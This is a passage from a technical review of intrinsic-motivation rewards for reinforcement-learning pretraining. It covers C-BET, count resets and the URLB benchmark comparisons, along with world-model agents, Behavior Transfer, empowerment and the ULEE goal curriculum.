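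Because the counts are added in one denominator, the reward is large only if both are low. Moving to a new cell earns 1/300 if the resulting change has happened 298 times before. If the reward were 1/N(s′) + 1/N(c) instead, the same step would earn about 1, and the agent could do well just by walking to new places.

The counts also limit the light-switch problem. Suppose an agent stands at the switch with all counts at zero and flips it 20 times. It earns 1/2 the first time it turns the lamp on and 1/2 the first time it turns it off, then 1/4 each the second time, 1/6 each the third, and so on, for a total of about 2.9 points. With a constant reward of 1/2, it would earn 10 points and have no reason to stop.

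### What counts as a change

C-BET defines a change as the difference between the panoramic views before and after a step. Each panorama joins the views to the north, east, south and west, so turning on the spot does not register as a change. C-BET counts states using the agent's ordinary forward view.

Parisi and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by pretraining agents with different rewards and recording their actions in new environments.

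| Pretraining reward | Turning | Moving forward | Picking up, dropping or operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and panoramic changes (C-BET) | 22% | 52% | 24% |
| Panoramic changes only | 21% | 58% | 20% |
| Changes in the forward view only | 70% | 25% | 5% |

With the forward view, turning nearly always produces a change, and in a cluttered room that change is often unique. The agent therefore collects rare changes by spinning around.

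*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) reports a related weakness in ICM. Turning reveals cells that the agent could not see before. The forward model cannot predict these cells however long it trains, so the agent keeps earning reward for turning. ICM helped agents in mazes of three and four rooms, but with six rooms it was only slightly better than no intrinsic reward.

These results complicate the claim that some changes are interesting to any agent. C-BET counts what one agent has done, so a change is rare only relative to that agent's behaviour, and the designer decides which differences to count. Parisi and colleagues give an example where the agent's position is coded as 10 and a key as 5. If the reward is the raw size of a change, the agent gets more for walking than for picking up the key, because 10 is larger than 5.

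### Why the counts reset at random

Counts only go up, so the C-BET reward would eventually fade, as curiosity rewards do. To prevent this, C-BET resets the counts to zero with a probability of 0.001 at each step, or about once every 1,000 steps. The longest episodes in the experiments lasted 640 steps.

Resetting at the start of every episode, as RIDE does, would be simpler. Parisi and colleagues explain why it fails with a small chain of states. The agent always starts in A and can move to B or D. From B it alternates between B and C, while from D it can only stay in D. For simplicity, suppose that an episode has four steps and the reward is 1/N(s′). If the counts start at zero, the two routes earn:

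- B, C, B, C: 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3
- D, D, D, D: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.1

With a reset before every episode, the agent faces this choice each time, so it always goes to B and never learns to visit D. If the counts carry over instead, B and C each have a count of 20 after ten episodes. Another trip there earns only about 0.2, while D still earns 2.1, so the agent switches. Random resets usually leave the counts intact between episodes, and they don't favour the states near the start.

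C-BET agents pretrained with resets in a seven-room maze succeeded in 11.4% of episodes across ten tasks, before any training on the task reward. Agents pretrained without resets succeeded in 1.7%, and their actions were close to random. The maze was an especially hard place to learn from because it had little to interact with apart from unlocked doors.

### Adding the frozen policy to a new one

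A policy network in these experiments gives each action a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When the task arrives, C-BET freezes the pretrained network, whose scores are fᵢ, and starts a new network with scores fₑ. The agent acts on the sum:

policy = softmax(fₑ + fᵢ)

The environments have seven actions. Suppose the frozen network gives "pick up" a score of 2 in front of a key and gives the other six actions 0. If the new network's scores are near zero, the agent picks up the key with probability e² / (e² + 6), or 55%, compared with 14% if it chose evenly among the actions. To return to 14% in a task where keys are useless, the new network has to learn a score of −2 for that action.

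Parisi and colleagues start a new critic instead of transferring the pretrained one, so that its estimates refer only to the task reward. Freezing the policy also avoids the risk, mentioned by Xie and colleagues, that an agent may forget its pretrained behaviour during fine-tuning. The disadvantage is that any unhelpful pretrained behaviour stays in the sum permanently, and the new network must learn to outweigh it wherever it interferes.

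### From three environments to ten tasks

The main experiments used MiniGrid, the collection of gridworlds that includes DoorKey. Pretraining lasted 50 million steps and rotated through three environments, with shared counts. In the first, the agent had to find a key to reach a ball behind a locked door. The second added a box and put a ball in front of the locked door. The third was a small maze with unlocked doors. The agents then moved to ten tasks, most of them in new environments. Three of these tasks hid keys inside boxes, an arrangement the agents had never encountered in pretraining.

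Parisi and colleagues compared C-BET with rewards based on visit counts, RIDE, ICM and RND, using seven seeds for each. For every reward, they also trained agents from scratch on the sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward. This is a stronger baseline than training on the task reward alone, because the intrinsic reward helps these agents explore too.

C-BET agents did best overall, and in most environments their policy was close to optimal at the start of task training. Only they learned a six-room maze after transfer. Agents with visit-count rewards learned that maze from scratch but not after pretraining. Only C-BET agents solved the hardest hidden-key maze, both after transfer and from scratch.

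RIDE, ICM and RND generally did worse after transfer than when trained from scratch, except on the two easiest tasks, DoorKey and Unlock. Unlock is similar to DoorKey but ends as soon as the agent unlocks the door. The policies pretrained with these three methods were hardly better than random. All three methods rely on networks that learn to predict the world, and MiniGrid is simple enough that the networks learned to do this before the policy had explored much. The rewards then faded, as the theory of curiosity would suggest.

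No method learned to solve the largest maze, even though C-BET's frozen policy sometimes reached the goal before training on the task began. Parisi and colleagues attribute the failure to the new network, whose random initial scores interfered with the frozen policy's scores. Adding the two policies together can therefore lose some of what pretraining achieved.

The comparison leaves open how much of C-BET's lead came from rewarding rare changes, because C-BET was the only method with random resets. A separate ablation gave resets to all the rewards and measured success before any training on the task reward, averaged over ten tasks and three pretraining setups:

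| Reward during pretraining | Success rate |
|---|---|
| States and changes (C-BET) | 33.6% |
| States only | 28.4% |
| Changes only | 18.2% |

Adding a count of changes to a reward for visiting rare states raised success by about 5 points, and rewarding changes alone did much worse. Agents could therefore have achieved most of the success in this test with a coverage reward that never fades. C-BET's clearest advantage was in the mazes with hidden keys, where agents had to interact with several objects.

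The poor results for RIDE are also hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where the reward stayed high throughout training and agents explored ten rooms without a task. Parisi and colleagues built on the RIDE code, but they describe the reward as the squared distance between features. Squaring shrinks small distances, which may have contributed to the reward's fading. They also used different pretraining environments.

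### When a useless habit improved transfer

Another MiniGrid test shows the risk of judging a pretraining reward by whether it looks sensible. Parisi and colleagues pretrained agents in a seven-room maze, then repeated the experiment with a ball that changed colour at random whenever the agent used the "drop" action. The ball had no purpose and is a version of the noisy television, a standard trap for agents that seek novelty.

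It misled C-BET agents to some extent, and their success rate on the ten transfer tasks fell from 11.4% to 9.8%. Agents rewarded only for rare states were misled more, using "drop" for 22% of their actions instead of 6%, yet their success rate rose from 9.7% to 17.9%.

Agents pretrained with the ball did better on the later tasks, apparently because they spent less time opening and closing doors. In the maze without the ball, doors were the only objects, so agents learned to open and close them constantly. Adding the ball cut this from 29% of their actions to 7% and raised moving forward from 33% to 42%. Pointless dropping hurt performance on the later tasks less than pointless door-opening did.

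Any reward for changing objects would have the same problem if the pretraining environment contained only one kind of object. Pretraining in all three environments generally gave better transfer than pretraining in just one, which suggests that transfer depends on the variety of possible changes as well as on the reward formula.

### Walking through scanned apartments

Parisi and colleagues also tested C-BET in Habitat, a simulator with realistic images of indoor scenes. They pretrained agents for 2 million steps in one apartment and then placed them in seven other scenes without further training. C-BET agents visited more than twice as many distinct positions as agents with any of the other intrinsic rewards. In many scenes, the other agents visited fewer positions than a random policy.

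This result provides little evidence about changing objects, because the agent could only move forward, turn left and turn right. It could change only its own view. The experiment also had no task reward, so it measured how well a habit of exploring carried over to new buildings. That habit would probably help an agent search for a target, but might be of little use if the target were always near the starting point.

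### C-BET in an agent that learns a world model

The MiniGrid and Habitat experiments used IMPALA, which learns a policy from the experience of many copies of the agent running in parallel. In *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Ferrao and Cunha (2025) combined C-BET with DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy largely on experience simulated by that model.

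They first trained agents from scratch with the task reward plus the C-BET bonus, using five runs for each combination. In Crafter, the two-dimensional survival game, the bonus gave DreamerV3 a modest gain. In MiniGrid's Unlock task, it lowered the returns and made them vary more between runs. DreamerV3 did worse than IMPALA on this task even without the bonus.

In the transfer experiments, agents trained for a million steps with only the C-BET reward, then for another million on the task. The MiniGrid agents moved from DoorKey to Unlock, and the Crafter agents moved from one fixed world to randomly generated ones. In MiniGrid, DreamerV3's return stayed near zero for the first 200,000 steps, while IMPALA's was higher, but DreamerV3 later overtook IMPALA. In Crafter, DreamerV3's return was higher throughout.

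These transfer results come from a single run per algorithm and environment. Ferrao and Cunha also smoothed the curves with a rolling average over 200,000 steps, so the timing of the recovery is approximate. Every agent in this comparison was pretrained with C-BET, so the comparison cannot show whether DreamerV3 would have learned faster without pretraining.

### Why the same reward helped one agent and hurt another

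Ferrao and Cunha suggest that C-BET encourages behaviour that does not match the goal in MiniGrid. This explanation is weak on its own, because Unlock requires the agent to pick up a key and open a door, which are the changes that C-BET rewards most. IMPALA also benefited from the same reward in MiniGrid.

The learning algorithm is a more likely cause of the loss in agents trained from scratch, since they had no pretrained policy that could interfere. DreamerV3 has to predict rewards because it trains its policy on imagined trajectories. The C-BET reward depends on counts that the agent cannot observe and that can drop to zero at any moment. The same pickup may earn 1/2 at one step and 1/40 at another, which would make the reward difficult to predict. IMPALA learns from the rewards it receives, so it may be less affected. Nobody has tested this explanation.

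Tuning may also have affected the results. Ferrao and Cunha chose the bonus weight by trying a few values with one run each. Their hardware also limited how much DreamerV3 could train on imagined experience, and its Crafter scores were below the published ones. In a rough test with one run per setting, the benefit of C-BET in Crafter appeared to shrink as this training increased.

How the policies are combined after transfer could also matter. DreamerV3's policy depends closely on its own world model, so Ferrao and Cunha kept two complete agents, one frozen and one new, and combined their action scores. The new agent had to learn its world model from scratch and could benefit from the old model only through the frozen agent's choice of actions. Yet a model of how keys and doors work is arguably the most useful thing DreamerV3 could bring from DoorKey to Unlock.

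In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in Dreamer agents playing Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter. After pretraining, they kept the world model and the stored experience but restarted the actor and critic. With 5 million steps of pretraining and 500,000 steps on the task, the best agents scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for agents trained from scratch for 500,000 steps. The best reward was Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime.

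An agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to match that score. This is six times the task budget but less than the 5.5 million steps the pretrained agent used in total, so pretraining would reduce the total number of steps only if it were reused for several tasks.

Keller and colleagues also varied how long the new policy trained inside the frozen world model before training on the real task. In Craftax, raising this from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policy's initial score but lowered its score after further training. With 500,000 updates, it adapted even less well. A policy can apparently fit an incomplete world model too closely. The results don't include DreamerV3 with C-BET in MiniGrid, but they make it plausible that keeping the world model and discarding the policy would have worked better there.

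### Telling the agent which changes matter

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched automatically for a good reward based on four general events in MiniGrid: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and operating a door or box. The search tried 120 candidates chosen by an optimisation algorithm and 120 chosen at random, and scored each by how well agents learned two training tasks. The algorithm selected a reward that agents receive for the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each episode, and repeatedly for new views.

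Metoyer then used this reward as a bonus on a third task, where a key in a side room opens a locked door. The agents started from random weights, so only the reward carried over to the new task. Averaged over the whole of training, their success rate was 46%, compared with 0.4% for agents with only the task reward and 6% for agents with a bonus for new views. Agents with an older, hand-designed reward, which on this task counted only key pickups and the opening of the locked door, reached 77%. They solved the task in all 20 runs, while agents with the searched reward solved it in 4.

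On one training task, the hand-designed reward used general events, and agents succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 35% for the searched reward. Metoyer suggests that on the third task, agents with the searched reward collected their only door reward at an ordinary door before they reached the locked one. The two rewards also differed in whether the door reward became available again, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of naming the right objects. Its results do fit those of Marino and colleagues, where a reward designed around the later test did better than a general reward for changing items.

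In robotics, rewards based on touch can encourage interaction without specifying an object. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) trained several networks to predict a simulated gripper's visual and tactile inputs, and rewarded the robot for actions on which the networks' predictions disagreed. The robot rarely touched the object when the reward was based only on vision, but when the reward included touch, it learned to grasp and lift the object without any task reward.

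Iten and colleagues then discarded the exploration policy and kept the data. They labelled the stored experience with a pick-and-place reward and trained a new policy on it, with no further practice in the environment. Data from touch-driven exploration gave strong results. With four objects on the table, the robot concentrated on about one when rewarded for touch alone, and on about two when the reward also included vision. The touch-only reward was slightly better for the later task, which involved only one object. A task with several objects might favour the combined reward, but they did not test this.

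The definition of contact also matters. *ContactExplorer* (2026) counts which fingers of a robot hand touch which parts of an object. It does not reward unusual contact forces, because they are noisy, or new distances between hand and object, because a hand can vary its distance without touching anything. *CDE* (2025) uses a more task-specific reward, based on errors in reconstructing the outline of a target object in the camera image. This draws the robot to unfamiliar views of that object, but someone has to specify the target, so the reward is not fully intrinsic.

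### Tasks that punish curiosity

Parisi and colleagues warn that their method assumes rare changes lead toward the task reward. If they don't, a highly exploratory policy may delay learning. The environment may also contain harmful objects that would have attracted the agent during pretraining. Their example is an autonomous car, which must not run over pedestrians out of curiosity. As a partial remedy, they propose multiplying the frozen policy's scores by a weight that shrinks during task training. The frozen policy's influence would then fade, but it would still draw the agent toward harmful objects early on, before the new network has learned to avoid them.

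Raileanu and Rocktäschel raised a similar concern about RIDE and tested it in a gridworld with moving obstacles. Chasing the obstacles brought a large intrinsic reward, but a collision carried a 1-point penalty and ended the episode. The agents learned to avoid the obstacles, but they received the penalty from the start of training. A pretrained agent would first have spent millions of steps learning to chase them.

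## Benchmark studies: how curiosity, coverage and skill rewards compare after fine-tuning

The C-BET experiments took place mostly in gridworlds, where an agent can pick things up and open doors. In URLB, the agent controls a body, and nearly everything it can change is its own posture and position. Laskin and colleagues trained otherwise identical agents, each with one of eight intrinsic rewards, so differences between their scores after fine-tuning should come from what was rewarded. Later experiments on the same tasks showed that the type of agent, and which of its parts were kept for fine-tuning, mattered much more than the choice among good rewards.

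### Eight rewards on one learning algorithm

Each body has four tasks, and the agent pretrains separately on each body:

- A two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane has to stand, walk, run or flip.
- A four-legged robot in three dimensions has to stand, walk, run or jump.
- A robotic arm with a three-fingered gripper has to reach one of four targets.

Every experiment has a state version and a pixel version. In the state version, the agent receives exact measurements of the body, so pretraining mainly has to teach it how to behave. In the pixel version, it receives camera images and must also learn to perceive. The state version uses DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and the pixel version uses DrQ-v2, its counterpart for images.

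Five of the rewards are ICM, RND, Disagreement, APT and DIAYN. The other three are variations on coverage and skill discovery. ProtoRL rewards coverage, as APT does, but groups the stored experience into clusters and measures distances to the cluster centres. State Marginal Matching (SMM) rewards a skill for reaching states that it rarely visits and that distinguish it from other skills. APS adds APT's coverage reward to a reward for states typical of the current skill. The comparison covered two versions, twelve tasks, ten seeds and four saved copies of each agent, which took nearly 8,000 fine-tuning runs.

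Laskin and colleagues would consider the benchmark solved if an agent needed only 100,000 steps of fine-tuning to match the same learner trained on the task reward for 2 million steps. No method came close on most tasks, and the best reached 40 to 70% of that learner's performance.

The table shows results for agents that learn from pixels, after 2 million steps of pretraining, averaged over the four tasks for each body. The percentages are calculated from URLB's scores and the full-training scores that *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* lists for the same tasks.

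| Pretraining reward | Family | Two-legged body | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | None | 13% | 25% |
| ICM | Curiosity | 28% | 36% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | 40% | 22% |
| RND | Curiosity | 31% | 43% |
| APT | Coverage | 7% | 18% |
| ProtoRL | Coverage | 29% | 21% |
| SMM | Skill | 6% | 21% |
| DIAYN | Skill | 16% | 30% |
| APS | Skill | 7% | 23% |

A curiosity reward did best on each body, but not the same one. Disagreement tripled the score of the two-legged body and slightly lowered that of the four-legged robot. On the arm, it reached about 50% on the two lower targets, compared with 12% for random weights. Over all twelve tasks, agents pretrained with Disagreement averaged 39%, and agents with random weights averaged 18%. Laskin and colleagues name ICM as the leading method from pixels, while the later paper names Disagreement, so the ranking of curiosity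 rewards is not settled.

Several rewards produced agents that did worse than agents with no pretraining. Agents pretrained with APT scored lower on both bodies than agents that started from random weights, and they scored almost zero on the arm.

### The ranking changes with the agent's senses

The results from states look very different. This table gives average scores on the four-legged robot's tasks, again after 2 million steps of pretraining.

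| Pretraining reward | From states | From pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 254 | 224 |
| ICM | 203 | 325 |
| Disagreement | 673 | 197 |
| RND | 671 | 381 |
| APT | 464 | 163 |

Pretraining with the disagreement reward gave some of the best results when agents observed states, but worse results than no pretraining when they observed pixels. ICM showed the opposite pattern. Both rewards depend on a model that predicts the next observation, and predicting joint measurements is a different problem from predicting image features. How the rewards compare therefore also depends on the type of observation.

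Pretraining helped less on the two-legged body. Among agents that learned from states, those starting with random weights scored 748 on walking after 100,000 steps, and those pretrained with ICM, Disagreement, RND or APT scored between 713 and 828. Laskin and colleagues conclude that, with state inputs, random weights are competitive with most pretraining methods. They name APT and ProtoRL as the best methods for state inputs, although Disagreement and RND scored well above APT on the four-legged robot.

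Most methods performed 20 to 50% worse when agents received pixels instead of states. Laskin and colleagues take this as evidence that agents need better ways of learning to perceive during pretraining.

Liu and Abbeel had obtained much better results with APT from images than URLB did. Their agents pretrained for 250 million steps on each of 26 Atari games, then trained for 100,000 steps with the game's reward. The median score was 47.5% of a human expert's, compared with 26.8% for the same learner without pretraining. The encoder may explain part of the difference from URLB. Liu and Abbeel trained theirs to tell images apart, while URLB's version of APT trained an encoder to predict actions and their effects. Replacing Liu and Abbeel's encoder with a fixed random one lowered the median Atari score to 33%.

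Liu and Abbeel also compared APT with DIAYN, which they adapted to images, and with VISR, a skill-discovery method that represents the value of each skill in a reusable form. DIAYN's median was below 2% with either kind of encoder. VISR had a lower median than APT but a higher mean across all 57 Atari games. APT did better in games that are hard to explore, and VISR did better in games with dense rewards. They suggest that coverage prepares an agent to search, while VISR's value estimates help it adapt when feedback is plentiful.

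### Why skill rewards fell behind

At 2 million steps, no skill reward had the best average on any URLB task. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the methods had too few skills. DIAYN used 16 separate skills, while SMM described each skill with 4 numbers and APS with 10. A small set of skills is easier for the discriminator to tell apart, but it covers only a fraction of what a body can do.

URLB's fixed episode length may make this worse. An agent that has fallen keeps collecting reward, as on Božić and colleagues' half-cheetah, so the easiest skills to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground. In tests where a fall ends the episode, the skills all involve staying upright, and a small set is enough. This is still a hypothesis, because Laskin and colleagues did not vary the number of skills or the rule for ending an episode.

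Fine-tuning may also have put skill rewards at a disadvantage. Every method started from its pretrained weights and continued training on the task reward, and Laskin and colleagues think that agents with a choice of skills probably need a different fine-tuning strategy.

### Every reward arrives at once

URLB gives each of its eight rewards at every step, so it compares what to reward but not when to reward it. It does not include VIC. The benchmark would still be a good place to test timing. Its version of DIAYN draws a new skill every 50 steps, so an experimenter could add up the rewards over those steps and give the total on the last one, keeping the tasks, learner and fine-tuning unchanged.

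A second version could reward only the final state of each skill, as VIC does. If DIAYN's skills fail because the agent is rewarded for taking a distinctive pose early and holding it, this version should reduce the problem. Comparing the two versions would separate the effect of delaying the reward from the effect of ignoring the intermediate steps. Without such a test, the poor results for skill rewards apply only to those given at every step.

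### When more pretraining made agents worse

Laskin and colleagues plotted performance against pretraining time for all 18 combinations of reward family, body and type of input. In 9 of them, performance did not improve or got worse, although they had expected longer pretraining to help.

Methods differ widely, which the averages don't show. When the four-legged robot learned from states, its average score after fine-tuning rose from 315 with 100,000 steps of RND pretraining to 671 with 2 million. On the arm, the same increase in APS pretraining lowered the score from 165 to 84. Agents that started from random weights scored 100 on the arm, so APS helped at 100,000 steps but hurt at 2 million.

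Fading curiosity rewards could cause such losses, but APS also declined, and its coverage term does not fade in the same way. Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021) point out a related problem in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*: many intrinsic rewards encourage the agent to visit a wide range of states over the course of training, so its final policy may not explore widely.

### From 39% to 94%, mostly without a better reward

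*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* came close to solving the image version with the same pretraining and fine-tuning budgets. It replaced DrQ-v2 with DreamerV2, which, like its successor DreamerV3, learns a world model and trains the agent inside it. The table shows the results as the changes are added one by one.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, no pretraining | 17.7% |
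| DreamerV2, no pretraining | 28.2% |
| DrQ-v2, pretrained with Disagreement | 39.0% |
| DreamerV2, pretrained with Plan2Explore | 76.6% |
| The same, with a choice of which parts to fine-tune | 83.1% |
| The same, with a planner | 88.9% |
| The same, with Latent Bayesian Surprise as the reward | 93.6% |

Plan2Explore is Disagreement adapted to a world model, so its higher score (76.6%, against 39.0% for Disagreement) comes mainly from using DreamerV2 instead of DrQ-v2 as the agent, not from a different reward. DreamerV2 still needed pretraining to reach that score, since it reached only 28.2% without it. Pretraining added 48 points to DreamerV2 and 21 to DrQ-v2.

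The last row changes the reward to Latent Bayesian Surprise, which measures how far a new observation shifts the world model's estimate of the current situation from what it had predicted. This added 4.7 points, about 9% of the improvement over Disagreement with DrQ-v2. The share might differ if the changes were made in another order, but the world model would still be the largest contribution by far. The two groups of agents also use slightly different standards for 100%, but this hardly affects the comparison, since the final agent scores about 95% by URLB's standard.

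This happens because a DrQ-v2 agent learns everything, including its encoder, to maximize the intrinsic reward. When that reward is removed, much of what the agent learned is no longer useful. A world model learns how the body moves, which is the same for every task. The intrinsic reward affects the model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect.

Using a world model also changed the effect of longer pretraining. Performance improved over the 2 million steps for every family of rewards. Extending pretraining to 5 million steps brought further gains, mostly before 4 million. After that, performance dropped slightly on the two-legged body with Plan2Explore and on the arm with APS.

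The choice of reward still mattered for individual bodies. Curiosity and coverage worked best for the two walking bodies, but on the arm, skill rewards and even random actions worked better than either. Random actions keep the arm near its starting position, while novelty-seeking agents often move it far away, usually further from the target.

A further analysis tested whether agents do worse on tasks whose solutions are still surprising under their intrinsic reward, calculated along an expert's path. The correlation between this reward and the agent's score on the same task was −0.60 (p = 0.04) for Latent Bayesian Surprise, −0.54 (p = 0.07) for ICM, −0.34 for Plan2Explore and close to zero for RND. A negative correlation makes sense, because if the expert's movements are still surprising under the agent's model, the model will be a poor guide to planning them. With twelve tasks and four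 rewards, though, one result just below 0.05 is weak evidence.

URLB keeps the body and its physics the same between pretraining and fine-tuning, which favours world models. The researchers therefore fine-tuned agents on bodies with delayed controls, random disturbances and legs of varying length. Pretraining on the normal body still gave better results than training from scratch for 100,000 steps. With mild or moderate changes to the four-legged robot, it also beat training from scratch for a million steps. With severe changes, it was no longer clearly better than pretraining on random actions.

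### Which parts of the agent to keep

After the type of agent, the biggest question in these experiments is which pretrained networks to load when fine-tuning begins. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* tested this by keeping different sets of networks for each of its pretraining rewards. Keeping the world model gave the largest benefit, while keeping the critic consistently hurt performance.

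The pretrained actor's effect depended on the task reward. It helped a little on the two-legged body and a lot on the four-legged robot, where the agent gets useful feedback as it moves, but it hurt on the arm, where the reward is sparse. To check this explanation, the researchers varied the size of the rewarded area around the arm's target. The smaller the area, the more the pretrained actor hurt performance. An exploratory habit can therefore hurt on sparse tasks, even though they seem to call for exploration, if it takes the agent to the wrong places.

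Liu and Abbeel found pretrained value estimates more useful. In five Atari games, they compared agents that kept the pretrained final layers of the actor and critic with agents that reinitialized them. Keeping the layers worked better in four games, including Alien, where it raised the score from 1,755 to 2,615. They warn that the outcome depends on how well the intrinsic and task rewards match, and that fine-tuning a value function works best when the two are of similar size. If intrinsic rewards lead a critic to predict a return of 500 in a state where the task offers at most 5, the agent must unlearn a hundredfold error before the critic can guide it. They think this mismatch may be why APT did less well in games with dense rewards, and they suggest reinitializing the final layers when the scales differ greatly.

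Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, tested an agent's components more systematically. They used a version of MuZero, which plans by searching through sequences of imagined actions, and a model-free counterpart, which learns the value of actions without predicting their effects. All pretraining used RND. In Crafter, the agents pretrained for 150 million steps, then trained for a million steps with the task reward.

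| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Crafter score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |

The Crafter score is a kind of average success rate over 22 achievements that gives extra weight to rare ones. The same intrinsic reward nearly quadrupled the score when pretraining and fine-tuning were both model-based, and raised it much less in the other combinations. Some of that advantage arose during pretraining, because the model-based agents explored more effectively.

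Walker and colleagues then restarted parts of the best agent before fine-tuning:

1. Restarting the layers that read predictions from the world model caused a small loss.
2. Restarting the world model as well caused a further loss.
3. Restarting the policy that suggests actions to the planner caused another.
4. Restarting the layers that predict reward and value from the current observation made no noticeable difference.

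Both studies support keeping the world model, and neither found a benefit in keeping the value estimates. Keeping the policy helped in Crafter but hurt on URLB's arm. Crafter has 22 achievements spread over a large world, so an agent that travels widely is likely to find some of them, whereas the arm has a single target, often close to the arm's starting position.

The benefit shrank when the environment changed. In RoboDesk, where a robot arm handles a fixed set of objects, pretraining sped up learning on the harder tasks but did not raise final performance. In Meta-World, the later tasks had objects that were absent from pretraining. Pretrained model-based agents slightly outperformed those trained from scratch for the first 20 million of about 85 million frames, then lost their lead. Pretrained model-free agents did worse than those trained from scratch. Walker and colleagues suspect that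 learning how the arm moves was not enough when the objects were new.

### Borrowing the old policy without overwriting it

Fine-tuning changes the pretrained policy from the first update, so the agent may lose its exploratory behavior before it leads to any reward. Campos and colleagues avoid this with Behavior Transfer, which freezes the pretrained policy and trains a new one that can use it.

The first method, called a flight, gives the frozen policy control for a number of steps at random moments. Most flights are short, but a few are very long, which gives the agent a chance to reach distant places. The second method adds an extra action, so the agent in the two-room example would have a sixth option: do whatever the frozen policy would do. If the frozen policy steps forward, the new agent updates its estimates for both "step forward" and "follow the frozen policy". It can therefore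 learn where the frozen policy is worth following and ignore it elsewhere. C-BET, by contrast, adds the frozen policy's scores to every decision.

The frozen policies were trained on up to 16 billion frames of Atari play without the game's reward. Most of the experiments used Never Give Up, whose novelty reward partly resets every episode, so it does not fade. The new agents then trained for 5 billion frames with the game's reward. That is 1.25 billion steps, or 12,500 times URLB's fine-tuning budget, so these experiments test how good an agent eventually becomes as well as how quickly it adapts.

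On 12 games, agents with Behavior Transfer had a median score of 368, where 100 is human level, compared with 196 for the same learner without a pretrained policy. Removing either the flights or the extra action lowered the median to 224. In games that are hard to explore, Behavior Transfer nearly doubled the median of the strongest baseline. It also worked with policies pretrained on RND.

Campos and colleagues compared Behavior Transfer with loading the pretrained weights into the new agent. Loading the weights sped up early learning, especially in games with dense rewards, but was not enough on its own in the hard exploration games. Loading everything except the final layers worked better than loading the whole network. Those layers hold most of the old policy's action preferences, so this result suggests that a new agent can benefit from pretrained perception while learning afresh which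 actions to choose. Combining the weights with Behavior Transfer gave further gains in some games.

In Atari games, reaching new states often goes along with a high score, so a long pretraining phase might simply have taught the agents to play the games. To test this, the researchers changed how the games awarded points. In one version of Ms. Pac-Man, agents earned points only for eating vulnerable ghosts and lost 10 for each dot they ate. In one version of Hero, they earned 1,000 points for rescuing a miner and lost 300 for blowing up a wall. The pretrained policies often did badly under these rules, sometimes scoring below zero, but new agents that used them still learned more than agents without them. A pretrained policy could help even if it was bad at the task, as long as it reached places from which the new agent could learn.

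The same experiments show that an agent's score before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to its score afterwards. In Montezuma's Revenge, longer pretraining improved the final result even when the pretrained policy's game score did not rise. In Pong, where random exploration is enough to find the reward, the length of pretraining made no difference.

### Empowerment as preparation

URLB did not test the original form of empowerment. Schneider and colleagues tested it as a pretraining reward in a gridworld where the agent must reach a goal cell. They pretrained one policy to seek cells with many possible futures, then fine-tuned it separately for each possible goal. This took 835 runs for each of the simpler learning algorithms.

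The benefit of pretraining depended on the algorithm. REINFORCE, a basic method that updates the policy from the returns of whole episodes, learned much faster after pretraining. An actor-critic method gained less. PPO, a widely used and more advanced actor-critic method, showed no clear improvement with or without the pretrained critic. DQN, which learns the values of actions, improved modestly in speed and final performance. Schneider and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly stabilizes noisy updates, which matters less for algorithms that already stabilize them.

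They also compared two ways of using empowerment. One policy moved toward cells with high empowerment. The other chose actions that made the most of the control available in each cell, without seeking cells with higher empowerment. They say this second policy visits every state equally often. It corresponds to the best starting point in the geometric theory of Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, yet the first policy led to faster fine-tuning. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the worst case, while the experiment averaged over goals.

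An intermediate horizon worked best. Looking one step ahead gave little benefit, and looking too far ahead was also less effective. The discounted version did well without a search for the right horizon.

These experiments included no agents pretrained with curiosity or coverage rewards, so their results can't be ranked against those for URLB's rewards. They also used the grid's true transition probabilities, which an agent learning from images would have to estimate.

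### Goals that the agent sets for itself

Pappalardo (2026) argues in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* that pretraining should reward the ability to work out an unfamiliar task over several attempts, because a good agent will need it later. His method, ULEE, gives an agent a hidden goal and several episodes to discover and achieve it. The agent remembers its earlier attempts.

Four parts work together:

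1. A search policy explores each new world and earns more for reaching situations that the main agent would find hard to reproduce.
2. A predictor estimates the difficulty of each situation from the main agent's recent results.
3. The system picks a goal at random from those with an estimated failure rate between 10% and 90%.
4. The main agent trains on that goal over several episodes.

Difficulty here means the failure rate in the last few episodes, after the agent has had time to adapt, so a goal the agent always misses at first but reaches by the end counts as easy. The curriculum advances as the agent improves, so the reward does not fade the way a simple curiosity reward would.

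Pappalardo tested ULEE in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of gridworlds where objects can turn into other objects under rules that vary between worlds. The agents faced 100,000 combinations of goals, rules and objects that they had not seen in pretraining. Within 20 episodes, ULEE agents reached more than twice as many of these goals as DIAYN agents or agents acting at random. ULEE kept improving with up to 5 billion steps of pretraining, while DIAYN improved at first and then levelled off or declined, much as several rewards did in URLB.

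ULEE also gave agents a better start for long fine-tuning. Throughout fine-tuning of up to a billion steps on 2,048 fixed worlds, they outperformed DIAYN agents and agents trained from scratch. However, in two of the three test collections, ULEE agents earned no reward on 60% of tasks after a few episodes of adaptation, and no method solved 80% of tasks even after fine-tuning.

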